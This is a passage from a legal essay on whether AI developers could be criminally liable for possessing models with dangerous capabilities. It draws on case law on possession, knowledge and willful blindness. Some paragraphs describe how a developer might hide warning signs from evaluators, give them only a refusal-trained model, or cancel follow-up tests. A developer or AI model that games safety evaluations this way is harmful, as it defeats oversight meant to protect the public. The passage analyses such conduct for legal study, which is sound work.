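The verdicts in versions A and B therefore depend on how a court describes the capability.

Suppose a court treats the weights as a box and the capability as its contents. Under the rule in Warner's case, the developer in B had the right to look inside and did not, so a jury could infer that it accepted whatever the model could do. That inference is much weaker for the developer in A, which looked and found nothing. The developer in A would still need to show that it was mistaken about the kind of thing it had. If it knew that the model wrote good code and was wrong only about whether it could write attack code, the court might compare this to mistaking heroin for aspirin, which is not a mistake about kind.

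Now suppose the capability is a quality of the weights, as being heroin is a quality of a tablet. The developer knows it has the weights, and a mistake about their quality does not affect possession. The developer is therefore guilty in both versions, despite the test it ran in A, unless the statute provides a defense.

| Rule applied | A: tested, found nothing | B: never tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
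| *Warner*, capability as contents | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| *Warner*, capability as quality | Guilty | Guilty |
| *McNamara* and section 28 | Probably not guilty | Depends on whether it had reason to suspect |
| *Beaver* | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| *Kuchinski*, capability as a hidden file | Not guilty | Not guilty |

A court can decide the case under section 28 or the Canadian rule without settling whether a capability is a content or a quality. Under section 28, it considers whether the developer had reason to suspect the capability, and under the Canadian rule, whether the developer knew what it had.

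For most capabilities, "quality" seems a better description than "contents". Warner could have taken the tablets out of the box and kept the box. Nobody has an equally clean way to remove a model's hacking ability and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Moonshot's filtered model kept most of its new hacking skill. Also, nothing in the weights is hidden from the developer the way the money was hidden in the drawer, since the developer can read every number.

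### When a model does contain something

Memorized text is the exception, because a model can sometimes repeat a passage from its training data word for word, and it is natural to say that the model contains that passage. Two courts reached different conclusions on this point in copyright disputes, a week apart in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty argued before the English High Court that Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions, was an infringing copy of photographs used to train it. The judge disagreed because the model's weights did not store the photographs and never had. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, ChatGPT had produced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. A Munich court held that the model's weights contained copies of the lyrics, even though nobody could identify the numbers that made up a particular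 line. Both were trial-court rulings, so neither binds a higher court.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the evidence differed. The Munich court could compare lyrics the model had reproduced nearly intact with the originals, while the English judge considered a model that had learned from photographs without storing them. Both courts were also deciding whether something was a copy under copyright law, which is a different issue from the one in a possession offense, so neither decided what it means to possess a capability.

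Still, their reasoning helps separate two kinds of dangerous model. If a model had memorized a working recipe for a nerve agent and would recite it when asked, the Munich court's approach would support treating the recipe as part of the model's contents. The developer would then be in much the same position as a man with a document in a locked case. But a model that works out a new attack on software it has never seen isn't reproducing an original, so a court would have nothing to compare its output with. Even the Munich decision gives little support for treating that ability as part of the model's contents.

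### Whether anyone can possess a disposition

A more basic objection to the comparison is that a capability may not be the kind of thing a person can possess. It is what philosophers call a disposition, a fact about what something would do under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even while it sits on a shelf, because it would break if someone dropped it. Its owner possesses the glass, but it would be odd to say that he also possesses its fragility. On this view, a developer possesses a model's weights, and "possessing a capability" is only a loose way to describe what the model would do if someone ran it.

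This is a good reason not to think of a capability as an object inside a box. It is a weaker reason to reject the offense, because legislatures already define some prohibited items by their dispositions. New York did so with gravity knives, and the English statute that Okoro broke defines an "image" to include data "capable of conversion into an image." Under both laws, a person possesses a knife or a file, and its disposition determines whether it is prohibited. A ban on dangerous models could work the same way, since a person would possess the weights and the capability would make them illegal.

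The objection helps explain the drafting problem in the early version of SB 1047. A disposition is always relative to some conditions, so a statute that banned weights "capable of" causing mass harm, without saying how much further work on them to assume, might cover nearly every large model.

Porter's case suggests a limit, because the court asked what the defendant could retrieve with the skills and software he had, not what anyone could retrieve with any equipment. Applied to a model, this test would count a capability only if the developer could have elicited it with methods available to it at the time. A capability that nobody yet knew how to elicit would be like the 2,700 traces on Porter's hard drive, while one that took a few dollars of computing and a known technique would be more like the 875 deleted files, where a jury would have to consider the particular defendant. A large developer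 with its own security team would struggle to argue that the second kind of capability was beyond its control.

That limit would help the developer in version A more than the one in version B. If A's tests were as good as the methods of the time allowed, its developer could not have found the capability. The developer in B could perhaps have found it with an ordinary test, and choosing not to run that test does not make the capability impossible to find.

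The comparison with Porter has two weaknesses. Porter had tried to get rid of the images, while the developer has kept its model and means to use it. More seriously, the reason to ban a dangerous model is what an attacker could do with it. If someone steals the weights, the attacker's skill matters more than the developer's, and a rule based on the developer's skill would treat a model as harmless if the developer lacked the skill to bring out its dangerous capabilities. A statute could instead refer to what a competent attacker could achieve with a stated amount of time and money. This would fit the danger better, but the developer could then possess a prohibited model without having the skill to discover this.

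## Knowing what the item can do

A court may have to decide whether a developer who possesses a dangerous model is liable only if the developer knew what the model could do. The closest American precedent is *Staples v. United States* (1994), which concerned a rifle with a capability its owner said he did not know about.

### Harold Staples's rifle

Police and federal agents searched Harold Staples's home and found an AR-15, the civilian version of the military's M-16. An AR-15 normally fires one shot for each pull of the trigger. An M-16 has a switch that also lets it fire continuously. Many M-16 parts fit the AR-15, so AR-15s come with a metal stop that keeps an M-16 switch from turning to the continuous-fire setting. Staples's rifle had an M-16 switch, hammer and trigger, and somebody had filed off the stop. When agents tested the rifle, it fired several shots with one pull.

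The National Firearms Act, a federal law from 1934, defines such a weapon as a machinegun. Possessing an unregistered one carried up to ten years in prison, and the provision included no explicit mental state requirement. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically while he had it, and that it barely worked as an ordinary rifle because he often had to remove the spent casing by hand. He asked the judge to instruct the jury that the government must prove he "knew that the gun would fire fully automatically." The judge refused and told the jury it was enough that Staples knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be subject to regulation. The jury convicted him, and he received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine.

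The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by seven votes to two. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for five justices, held that the government had to prove Staples knew of the features that made his rifle a machinegun. Thomas explained that when a criminal statute does not specify a mental state, courts presume that the defendant must know the facts that make his conduct illegal. They make an exception for "public welfare" offenses, which mostly regulate dangerous goods such as narcotics. People who know they are handling such goods should expect strict rules and find out whether they are complying. Thomas did not think owning a gun gives the same warning. About half of American homes had one, and in most states buying a rifle was a simple transaction that would not alert a person to regulation any more than buying a car would.

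Thomas also worried about who else the government's rule would catch. Almost any semiautomatic can be converted into a machinegun, and some become one through ordinary wear, with no outward sign. Under the rule, a person who inherited such a rifle and left it in the attic could go to prison without ever having fired it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument transcript, *Harold E. Staples, III, Petitioner v. United States* (1993), a justice asks whether a buyer who knew nothing about a purely internal modification would be guilty, and James Feldman, the government's lawyer, says yes.

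The penalty also supported requiring knowledge. The early cases that did not require it mostly involved fines or short jail terms, such as $200 or six months for one offense in Massachusetts. Thomas wrote that if Congress had wanted to imprison unwitting gun owners for up to ten years, it would have said so more clearly. He added that Congress could still remove the knowledge requirement explicitly.

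Thomas did not expect prosecutors to have much trouble proving knowledge, partly because anyone who fires a fully automatic weapon immediately learns what it is. Using an AI model is less likely to reveal what it can do. A developer could run its model millions of times on office work without learning that the model can attack a power grid, because nobody has asked it to try.

### The argument that danger gives notice

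Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, thought the jury instruction was correct. Congress wrote the 1934 act to take submachine guns and sawed-off shotguns away from gangsters. The Attorney General told Congress that the text was deliberately modeled on a 1914 narcotics law, which the Supreme Court had already read as not requiring full knowledge of the facts. For decades, almost every federal court read the firearms act the same way. Congress later added knowledge requirements to other parts of the act but not to this offense.

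Stevens agreed that a person must know he has something dangerous enough to make regulation likely. He thought Staples did know this, because his gun was a semiautomatic that someone could readily convert into a machinegun. In his view, the owner of such a weapon should check whether anyone has converted it. Stevens admitted that this would sometimes be unjust, but thought Congress was entitled to put public safety first.

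He also thought the majority's rule would have odd results. The act covers shotguns with barrels shorter than 18 inches. Under the majority's rule, a man whose shotgun has a 17.5-inch barrel is guilty if he knows its length but not if he believes it is 18 inches, even though he knows in both cases that the gun is dangerous.

Thomas replied that "readily convertible" guns were not a usable category. The parties assumed that virtually all semiautomatics could be converted, so almost every owner would have the guilty knowledge. A rule that puts developers on notice because someone could make their model dangerous would have the same problem, since people can train nearly any large model further.

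### Opium, grenades, acid and bath salts

The argument about notice goes back to *United States v. Balint* (1922), a case about selling opium and coca derivatives. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove the sellers knew what the drugs were. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that Congress had weighed the possible injustice to an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers and chosen to protect the buyers. A seller therefore had to "ascertain at his peril" whether the law covered his goods.

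In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about hand grenades under the firearms act, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government did not have to prove that the defendants knew the grenades were unregistered. The Court reasoned that nobody would be very surprised to learn that possessing hand grenades is not innocent. Justice William Brennan, who agreed with the result, pointed out that the government still had to prove that the defendants knew they had the items and knew the items were grenades. The case is therefore weaker support for strict liability than it first appears, because it removed the knowledge requirement only for registration.

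*United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971) concerned a company that shipped sulfuric and hydrofluosilicic acids without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company could be guilty even if it did not know about the labeling rule. But the Court suggested that a shipper who mistook acid for distilled water would not be guilty.

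Six months after deciding Staples's case, the Court went further in *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994). A child pornography statute used the word "knowingly," but on the most natural reading it did not apply to the performers' ages. The Court applied it to their ages anyway, because otherwise a shop that returned a customer's developed film without looking at it could be guilty. Sexually explicit films of adults are generally lawful, so the performer's age separated lawful conduct from a serious crime. The dangerous capability has the same role in the working case, since it is lawful to train and keep a model without it.

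In 2015, Stephen McFadden, the seller of bath salts, relied on Staples's case to argue that the government had to prove he knew the chemical features that made his products illegal. The Court disagreed because, as SCOTUSblog noted, the justices saw "an important textual distinction" between the drug statute and the law in Staples's case. The drug statute bans "controlled" substances, so a defendant can know the relevant fact without knowing any chemistry. In its opinion, published by FindLaw, the Court also rejected the government's broader argument that it was enough to know that some law regulated the substance.

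Under McFadden's case, prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing that the defendant knew either the drug's legal status or its identity. A law on AI could allow either method or both. If an agency kept a list of prohibited models, a developer that knew its model was on the list would be guilty even if the agency had kept the reason secret. The statute in the working case has no list and defines the banned model by what it can do. That makes it more like the machinegun law, so the prosecution would have to prove that the developer knew about the capability.

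Thomas declined to draw a general line between crimes that require knowledge and crimes that don't, but his opinion depends on how dangerous the item looks to the person who has it, how common innocent ownership is, and how heavy the penalty is. Acids and grenades look dangerous, and few households own grenades. The Court has weighed the penalty less consistently. As Stevens pointed out, the narcotics law in *Balint* allowed up to five years in prison, and the Court still did not require the sellers to know what they were selling.

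### Guns that someone could convert

The firearms act also covers a weapon that doesn't fire automatically now but "can be readily restored" to do so. In 2006, two federal appeals courts had to decide what "readily" meant for the same model of rifle. The military had cut up old M-14 machineguns with a torch, and the dealer MK Specialties welded the halves back together and sold the resulting rifles as semiautomatics.

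The Sixth Circuit's *United States of America v. One Trw, Model M14, 7.62 Caliber Rifle* (2006) concerned a rifle that agents had taken from William Alverson. His own expert estimated that conversion would take four to six hours with the right machines, or two to three with handmade parts. The court assumed six hours and held that this counted as "readily." It drew eight factors from earlier cases: time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of parts, expense, how much of the weapon had to change, and whether the work might ruin it. It also held that "readily" depends on the object, so ten hours and $500 would be a quick restoration for a car but not for a skateboard.

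Two months later, the Ninth Circuit reached the same result for Mark Brown's rifle in *United States v. TRW Rifle 7.62X51MM Caliber, One Model 14 Serial 593006* (2006). Federal agents had converted an identical gun in 45 minutes with a hand grinder, a drill press and files. Brown's expert, MK Specialties owner Michael Kelly, said the job also needed a weld and would take about two hours. The court accepted his estimate and still had no doubt that the rifle was a machinegun.

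The two opinions and the earlier cases they discuss give a rough scale.

| What the conversion took | Readily restored? |
| --- | --- |
| Two minutes | Yes |
| One hour and $15 worth of parts | Yes |
| About two hours with ordinary tools and a weld (Brown) | Yes |
| Up to six hours with suitable machines (Alverson) | Yes |
| An eight-hour day in a machine shop | Yes |
| An expert gunsmith, tools costing up to $65,000, parts unavailable in the United States, and four to thirty hours or more | No |

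Judge Richard Griffin dissented in Alverson's case because he thought it defied common sense to call a four-to-six-hour job quick and easy. He preferred an earlier court's test, which was based on what a reasonably skilled worker could do with common tools, without the resources of a master machinist.

Some AI capabilities appear only after fine-tuning, and the eight factors work fairly well for them. The further training that Wei and colleagues tested took up to eight hours and cost less than $36. If similar training brought out a dangerous capability in another model, the low cost would put it near the top of the table. Even eight hours would only match the machine-shop job, which still counted as "readily." A capability that took months of work and a large new dataset would be closer to the bottom.

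Expertise is harder to judge because few people can fine-tune a model well, but those who can may publish the result for everyone else to use. Kelly raised the issue after a federal case against him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Kelly v. United States*, one question was whether a judge could rely on testimony about what a person with technical expertise could do. An AI statute would need to settle this in its text.

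The word "restored" could also cause trouble, because courts have read it differently. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the rifle had ever been able to fire automatically. It had, because it was made from two halves of M-14s, which could. Removing safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests fits this reading well, since the model had the ability before its developer suppressed it, but teaching a model something new does not fit. The Sixth Circuit was willing to read the word more broadly, to cover guns that had never been automatic. On that reading, a cheap conversion would count as restoring a capability even if the model had never had it.

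Both cases were civil forfeitures, in which the government takes property without convicting anyone, so neither decided what an owner has to know. MK Specialties had assured Alverson in writing that nobody could convert the rifle without ruining a main part. Alverson still lost the rifle, but the letter would have been good evidence for him in a criminal trial, where the prosecution would presumably have had to prove he knew conversion was easy. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers and relies on the developer's report that the model is safe would be in a similar position.

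### How specific the knowledge must be

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who agreed with the result in Staples's case, distinguished three things the government might have to prove: that the defendant knew he had the object, that he knew it was a dangerous weapon, or that he knew it had the characteristics that made it subject to regulation. She thought only the third requirement would protect people whose conduct seemed innocent. For AI, the government might similarly have to prove that a developer knew it had a model, that it knew the model was powerful, or that it knew the model could do the prohibited thing.

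Every developer in the working case knows that it has a model, and most would know that the model is powerful, because they would have compared it with others before deciding to use or sell it. If that knowledge were enough, the prosecution would hardly need to prove a mental state.

A legislature might instead ban any model that scores above a certain figure on a named test. The shotgun law sets a similar limit, which an owner can check by measuring the barrel. In a 1996 memo, *Application of Staples v. United States*, John Keeney, a senior Justice Department official, told prosecutors to prove knowledge of the illegal features for every weapon under the firearms act, although some courts had not required this for features that anyone could see. His suggested jury instruction requires proof that the defendant "knew he possessed a shotgun with a barrel length shorter than 18 inches." The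 government thus accepted the result that Stevens had found odd. For grenades, the memo requires proof that the defendant knew he had one.

A fixed legal limit on a test score would make knowledge easier to prove, because the test leaves a record. But unlike the length of a gun barrel, a model's score depends on how the tester runs the model. Simple changes raised the success rate of Wei and colleagues' agent from 58% to above 80%. If the limit were 70%, a developer that had seen only the 58% result could truthfully say it did not know its model was over the limit. The statute would have to specify the prompts, tools and number of attempts as well as the score, and the specification would soon be out of date.

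If the statute bans a capability, a test score is only evidence that the model has it. A developer that knows its model solves 81% of a set of hacking tasks may still believe that attackers would fail in practice, perhaps because defenders would notice them. If the developer is wrong about that, it has made a mistake of fact, which is a defense under the rule in Staples's case. But if it wrongly decides that the model's help to attackers isn't "material," that is probably a mistake of law. Developers are unlikely to separate these judgments when they discuss model safety, so a jury could have trouble telling which mistake a developer made.

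Rare successes raise a similar problem. At the oral argument, Staples's lawyer mentioned duck hunters whose guns might fire twice by accident. Feldman answered that a gun had to have the "general capability" of firing automatically, so one that misfired once or twice might not be a machinegun. A developer whose model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts might make the same argument. It would be less convincing for software, because an attacker can run a model 200 times overnight and use the one attempt that works, while a rifle that fires automatically once in 200 pulls is useless as a machinegun.

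### Rifle or grenade

How much a developer must know therefore depends largely on whether a court thinks a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) is more like a rifle or a grenade.

The main argument for treating a model like the rifle is that nobody can tell a prohibited model from a lawful one by looking at it. Both are files of numbers, and both may be used every day to debug code or summarize contracts. People keep and use such models openly, for ordinary reasons. Some people have downloaded published weights and never tested them for anything, which puts them in much the same position as the person with the inherited rifle in the attic.

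Thomas's example of a car is even closer to version A. He doubted that courts would interpret a statute that doesn't specify a mental state as allowing prison for a driver who didn't know his car's emissions had risen above the legal limit between inspections. The developer in A has also passed the inspection available at the time. In E, a new prompting technique may have made the model more dangerous after the developer's last test, much as wear can make a car's exhaust dirtier.

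The argument for treating these models like grenades starts with the few companies that train them, at enormous cost. Several already test for capabilities that could help someone cause mass harm, and they would hardly be surprised to learn that the law regulates such models. They also have the staff and laboratories to investigate, which most rifle owners don't, so Taft's reason for putting the risk on drug sellers applies at least as well to them.

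But the defendants in *Freed* knew they had grenades, and all grenades are dangerous. The label "frontier model" covers a much wider range of capabilities. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's hacking tasks, and the same model solved 81% after more training. Knowing that one has a frontier model is therefore more like knowing that one has a gun than knowing that the gun is a machinegun.

The rifle seems the better comparison for the statute in the working case if the penalty is a long prison term. The statute covers anyone who possesses a model, including people who only downloaded one. Thomas insisted that judges, not juries, decide what knowledge an offense requires and that the requirement stay the same from case to case, so a large developer would benefit from a rule meant to protect hobbyists. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the offense to companies that train the largest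 models and punishing it with fines. Innocent possession would be rarer and the penalty lighter, so a court might well decide that knowing the model was powerful was enough.

### The verdicts in A, B and E

The table shows the result under each possible knowledge requirement, assuming that the developer knows its model is powerful.

| What the developer must know | A: tested, found nothing | B: never tested | E: before discovery | E: after discovery |
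| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model is powerful | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| The model scored above a set figure | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if it knows the score |
| The model can do the prohibited thing | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty if it keeps the model |

The developers in A and B get the same verdict in every row, although only the developer in A looked for the danger. If only knowledge of the model's power is required, this careful developer is guilty too. English firearms law can be as harsh, as in *R v Deyemi*, where the defendants thought a stun gun was a torch. If knowledge of the capability is required, the developer in B is acquitted unless the prosecution can prove willful blindness, which means that the developer strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it.

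Taft also wrote in *Balint* that punishing ignorant sellers could encourage proper care. This reasoning supports punishing the developer in B, which could have run an ordinary test, much more strongly than punishing the developer in A, which had already taken the care expected at the time.

In E, the main dispute would probably be about when the developer found out. It might learn of the capability from a news report about an attack without seeing a test score, so a law based on scores could fail to cover that knowledge. Where the law requires knowledge of the capability, prosecutors can use indirect evidence. In McFadden's case, the Supreme Court mentioned concealment, evasive behavior toward the police and knowledge of a drug's effects. McFadden had also labeled his products "not for human consumption" and listed illegal drugs that they supposedly did not contain. A developer's terms of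 service that forbid building weapons would be weaker evidence, since a company may include such a ban as a routine precaution. An engineer's message describing a successful attack, followed the same day by new limits on who could use the model, would be much stronger evidence.

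## Suspicion, avoided tests and knowledge divided among staff

If a statute makes a developer liable only when it knows what its model can do, a developer that suspects a dangerous capability has a reason to stop testing. This may be why the developer in version C of the working case dropped the follow-up test after seeing warning signs. American courts treat some deliberate ignorance of this kind as knowledge, under the doctrine of willful blindness. Version D is harder in another way, because an evaluator knows about the capability but the people in charge do not, and a court has to decide whether the company knows.

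### The secret compartment

A man named Jewell drove into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the back seat. He testified that he did not know the marijuana was there. The jury could have decided that he was lying, but the evidence also supported the conclusion that he knew about the compartment, had good reason to think it held marijuana, and avoided checking so that he would have a defense if caught. The trial judge allowed the jury to convict him on that basis too.

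The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Jewell*. Browning (1976), writing for the majority, reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. He added that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain about, so someone who is aware that something is highly probable can be acting knowingly. He also worried that many drug couriers can truthfully say they have no positive knowledge of what they carry, and that a stricter rule would acquit any whom the jury believed.

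Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented with three other judges. He imagined a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may firmly intend to take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he thinks it very likely that the package contains drugs. The trial judge had told the jury about the intention to avoid learning, but not that Jewell also had to think it very likely that the car contained drugs, or that they should acquit him if he actually believed it contained none.

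The Ninth Circuit's *Deliberate Ignorance*, the instruction that federal judges in the western states use today, includes both of Kennedy's points. To find knowledge on this basis, the jury must conclude that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the fact existed and deliberately avoided learning the truth. It may not find knowledge if he actually believed the opposite or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish."

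### The copied deep fryer

The Supreme Court set out its own test in a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for sale outside the United States, so it carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer would infringe a patent, but did not tell him the fryer was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote that he had found no infringement.

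In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Court held that a jury could treat Pentalpha as having known about the patent. The opinion, published by FindLaw, requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. Justice Samuel Alito rejected that test because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and a person can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant. He found Pentalpha's silence toward its own lawyer the most telling evidence, and could think of no reason for it except to prepare a claim of "plausible deniability."

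Kennedy dissented again 35 years after Jewell's case, this time alone. He argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, since a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He also argued that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. Courts have nevertheless applied the Supreme Court's test in criminal cases.

An AI developer could do much the same as Pentalpha. Suppose its staff have seen worrying results, and it hires outside evaluators without telling them about those results. It gives them only the version of the model that it has trained to refuse dangerous requests, and later relies on their clean report. The report would be accurate about the version they tested, just as the lawyer's letter was accurate about the patents he had found.

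### The unread binder

Charles Yi's conviction is probably the closest precedent for version C. Yi ran a real estate company that bought a 204-unit condominium complex in California. His sister and his project manager testified that, while walking through the building before the purchase, he said or assumed that the ceilings contained asbestos. Test results in a binder from the seller confirmed this. At Yi's request, the project manager got a $437,000 bid for removing the asbestos, which Yi turned down. When sales slowed, the company hired a crew to scrape the ceilings, at $1,500 a unit for the first ten. Nobody told the contractor about the asbestos, and his workers wore only simple masks.

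Yi testified that he had not read the environmental reports, the paragraph about environmental review in the purchase documents, the loan agreement he signed, or an email mentioning the asbestos plan. He also said a manager had told him that an insurance agent's test was negative, although the test had found asbestos. *United States v. Charles Yi* (Goodwin, 2013) held that a jury could infer a deliberate pattern of not reading documents that might have shown whether asbestos was present. Yi was sentenced to 48 months in prison.

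The decision stretches "deliberate action" to cover a good deal of inaction. In a later appeal, the Ninth Circuit (2016) held that a jury could find deliberate ignorance in a woman's failure to ask questions, given the many unusual events around her. Kennedy had written in Jewell's case that suspicion followed by a failure to inquire was not enough. The two positions can perhaps be reconciled, because someone who repeatedly passes up easy chances to learn something is probably doing it on purpose, whereas a single missed chance is weaker evidence of purpose.

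### Which omissions are deliberate steps

Canceling a scheduled test after a bad result is the clearest example of a deliberate step. The schedule shows that the developer thought the test was worth running, and the timing suggests that the developer canceled it because of what it might show. A prosecutor would look for a message in which someone gave that reason. If nobody planned the test in the first place, there is much less evidence of a decision.

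Whether a ban on fine-tuning during tests is innocent depends on when and why the developer adopted it. Fine-tuning costs money and takes staff time, and a developer may never have included it in any test. The ban looks less innocent if an evaluator fine-tuned an early version, found that it could write working exploits, and was told the next morning never to fine-tune a model again.

An executive who keeps results out of writing usually still knows them. If he asks evaluators to report only by telephone, he hears the results, and the missing paperwork is evidence that he wanted to hide his knowledge. If he tells the evaluators not to report dangerous results to him at all, he is avoiding knowledge. A developer may also have a good reason to restrict written results, since a detailed account of a successful attack could help an attacker who stole it. In that case, one would expect a short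 list of people allowed to see the results, including someone with the authority to act on them.

The records look different when a developer is working within an ordinary budget. It cuts several tests at once, including some that had raised no concern, or it tests for the three dangers it considers most likely and leaves a fourth for the next quarter. These choices may be careless, but they are not attempts to avoid an answer. Limited resources are a weaker explanation when the missing step would have taken little time or money. Removing the asbestos would have been expensive for Yi, but reading the binder would have taken him an hour. A developer could blame its budget for declining to run three million more attempts, but it would have trouble doing so for dropping a follow-up test that needed a few dollars of computing.

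The prosecution doesn't have to show that the defendant wanted a defense in case she was charged. The Ninth Circuit suggests, though, that a judge may tell the jury that a person did not act deliberately if she failed to investigate because of safety concerns. The case involved drugs in a car, but the point also applies to some tests for biological weapons capabilities, which might require a model to write out instructions that nobody should have. A developer could reasonably refuse to run such a test. Its safety concerns would be convincing if it then treated the model as dangerous and restricted access to it, but much less convincing if it released the model soon afterward.

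These steps matter only if someone at the developer thought the capability highly probable. In a Ninth Circuit decision published on FindLaw, a driver named Cisneros had his car modified for smuggling without asking what he would be smuggling, but admitted that "of course" he suspected drugs. The warning signs in C may be much weaker, such as two working exploits in several hundred attempts. If the staff thought those were probably grading errors, the developer is not willfully blind, even if it canceled the test out of cowardice.

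### A five percent suspicion

Suppose the head of testing in version C thinks there is a 5% chance that the model can help an attacker cause mass harm. No court has fixed a number for "high probability," but 5% is far below any plausible reading. She can say in court that she thought the capability was probably absent. The severity of the harm doesn't matter, because the willful blindness test considers only how likely she thought it was that the capability existed.

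Whether a risk is unjustifiable, and so can count as reckless, depends on both the probability of harm and its severity. A builder who thinks there is a 5% chance that someone is asleep in a shed should look inside before knocking it down, but he could reasonably go ahead if the 5% chance were that someone had left a rake there.

Some invented figures show how this works for a model. Say that a model with the capability has a 1% chance of being stolen and used in an attack that kills 10,000 people. A 5% chance that the model has the capability then means

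0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 5 expected deaths.

It is hard to see what could justify skipping a follow-up test that would cost $50,000 and take a week. Skipping it could be justified if the test cost a billion dollars or if the likely harm were a few stolen passwords.

A defense lawyer could fairly make two arguments. The first is that the Model Penal Code requires the risk to be substantial as well as unjustifiable, and a jury might think a 5% probability is too low to be substantial. I doubt this would succeed where thousands of lives were at stake. The second is that the Code requires a gross deviation from normal conduct, and this developer's conduct is close to normal if every large developer keeps models about which its staff have a 5% suspicion. This argument is stronger, but it would weaken as testing became more common.

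Just Security discusses a California murder case as a guide for AI developers. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times. People repeatedly warned her about them, and she admitted she was not strong enough to hold them. The dogs killed a neighbor in the hallway of her apartment building. The trial judge thought murder required her to have known that death was highly probable, but the state's supreme court required only that she was aware of endangering another person's life. Just Security infers that prosecutors could probably convict a developer over harm its model caused only if the developer had ignored similarly specific and repeated warnings. A possession offense might require less, since prosecutors would have to prove recklessness only about what the model could do.

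If a developer keeps twenty models, each with an independent 5% chance of having the prohibited capability, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The developer then knows that it probably possesses a prohibited model, but it does not think any particular model is probably prohibited. A charge would normally name one model, so the developer would probably escape a finding of willful blindness on each charge, though it would find it harder to deny that it had disregarded a risk.

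### Accepting the risk in German law

German criminal law has no general category of recklessness. Under section 15 of the Criminal Code, an offense requires intent unless the statute expressly punishes negligence. But German courts read intent broadly, and it normally includes conditional intent, or *dolus eventualis*. A person has conditional intent if he recognizes that a result or fact is possible and accepts it, or at least resigns himself to it, to get what he wants. If he seriously trusts that the result will not occur or that the fact is not true, he is only consciously negligent.

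The classic case, from 1955, concerned two men who planned to rob an acquaintance. They considered strangling him unconscious with a leather belt, but were afraid of killing him and took a sandbag instead. The sandbag burst when they hit him with it, so they used the belt, and he died. The Federal Court of Justice upheld their murder convictions because, although they would have preferred him to live, they had accepted that he might die rather than give up the robbery.

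In version C, then, a German court would consider the attitude behind the decision to drop the test. One manager might write that if the capability is there, the company will have to live with it because the launch is on Tuesday. Another might honestly conclude that a bug in the grading software caused the odd results. If asked, both might have given a 5% chance that the capability was there, but only the first has conditional intent. Under the Model Penal Code, both could be reckless if they were aware of the risk and went ahead without a good reason.

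The German distinction matches a common intuition that indifference is worse than misplaced optimism. It is also difficult to apply, because managers rarely write such candid messages and can easily write optimistic ones. Courts have to infer acceptance largely from how obvious and serious the danger was, so they consider much the same questions as an American jury would.

### Blame for not finding out

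Willful blindness depends on the moral claim that a person who avoids the truth is as much to blame as one who knows it. Kennedy did not accept this claim, which philosophers discuss as part of the problem of culpable ignorance. Holly Smith's essay *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He doesn't know that the treatment is dangerous, but he would have known if he had read a recent issue of a medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act," an earlier wrong that leaves him ignorant when he later does harm.

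A natural explanation is that our blame of the doctor traces back to that earlier choice. The developer in version C made a comparable choice when it dropped the test. This also helps explain why the developer in B can be more sympathetic than the one in C. If it never occurred to anyone in B that an office assistant could hack a power grid, there may have been no moment when someone chose not to find out. Michael Zimmerman, another philosopher, has argued that blame for acting in ignorance must trace back to a wrong the person did knowingly. On his view, many careless people are not to blame at all, which most courts would find too generous.

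The usual objection to tracing is that it proves less than the law requires. When the doctor left the journal unread, he foresaw at most a small chance of missing something important. He can be blamed for taking that chance, but he did not choose to injure a baby. Similarly, a manager who dropped a test when she thought there was a 5% chance that the model had the capability chose to run a 5% risk. Treating her as if she knew about the capability would punish her for something much worse than what she chose. It would also make her guilt depend on luck, since another manager could make the same decision about a model that turned out to be harmless.

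Alexander Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) takes a middle position, that the law may treat a willfully ignorant person as if he knew, but only if his failure to inform himself was serious enough to make him as culpable as someone who did know. The person's reasons for staying ignorant matter a good deal. Kennedy made a related point in his FindLaw dissent, comparing a lawyer who knowingly presents a client's lies with one who avoids learning that the client is lying. He thought it far from obvious that they were equally to blame, and suggested that the answer may depend on why the second lawyer stayed ignorant.

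The reply seems right about a developer with a 5% suspicion but much weaker about one with a 90% suspicion, who foresaw nearly everything that a knowing developer would have. Possession also differs from the doctor's case in a way that helps the prosecution, because the developer in C still has the model and could run the dropped test now, whereas the doctor's chance to read the journal had passed by the time he treated the baby. Each day the developer doesn't run the test, it chooses again not to, with whatever it has learned since.

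### The evaluator who kept quiet

In version D, an evaluator saw the capability, but the people in charge did not learn of it. As far as we know, nobody avoided finding out. If the defendant were a hobbyist working alone, the knowledge would obviously be his, but a company has only the knowledge that the law attributes to it.

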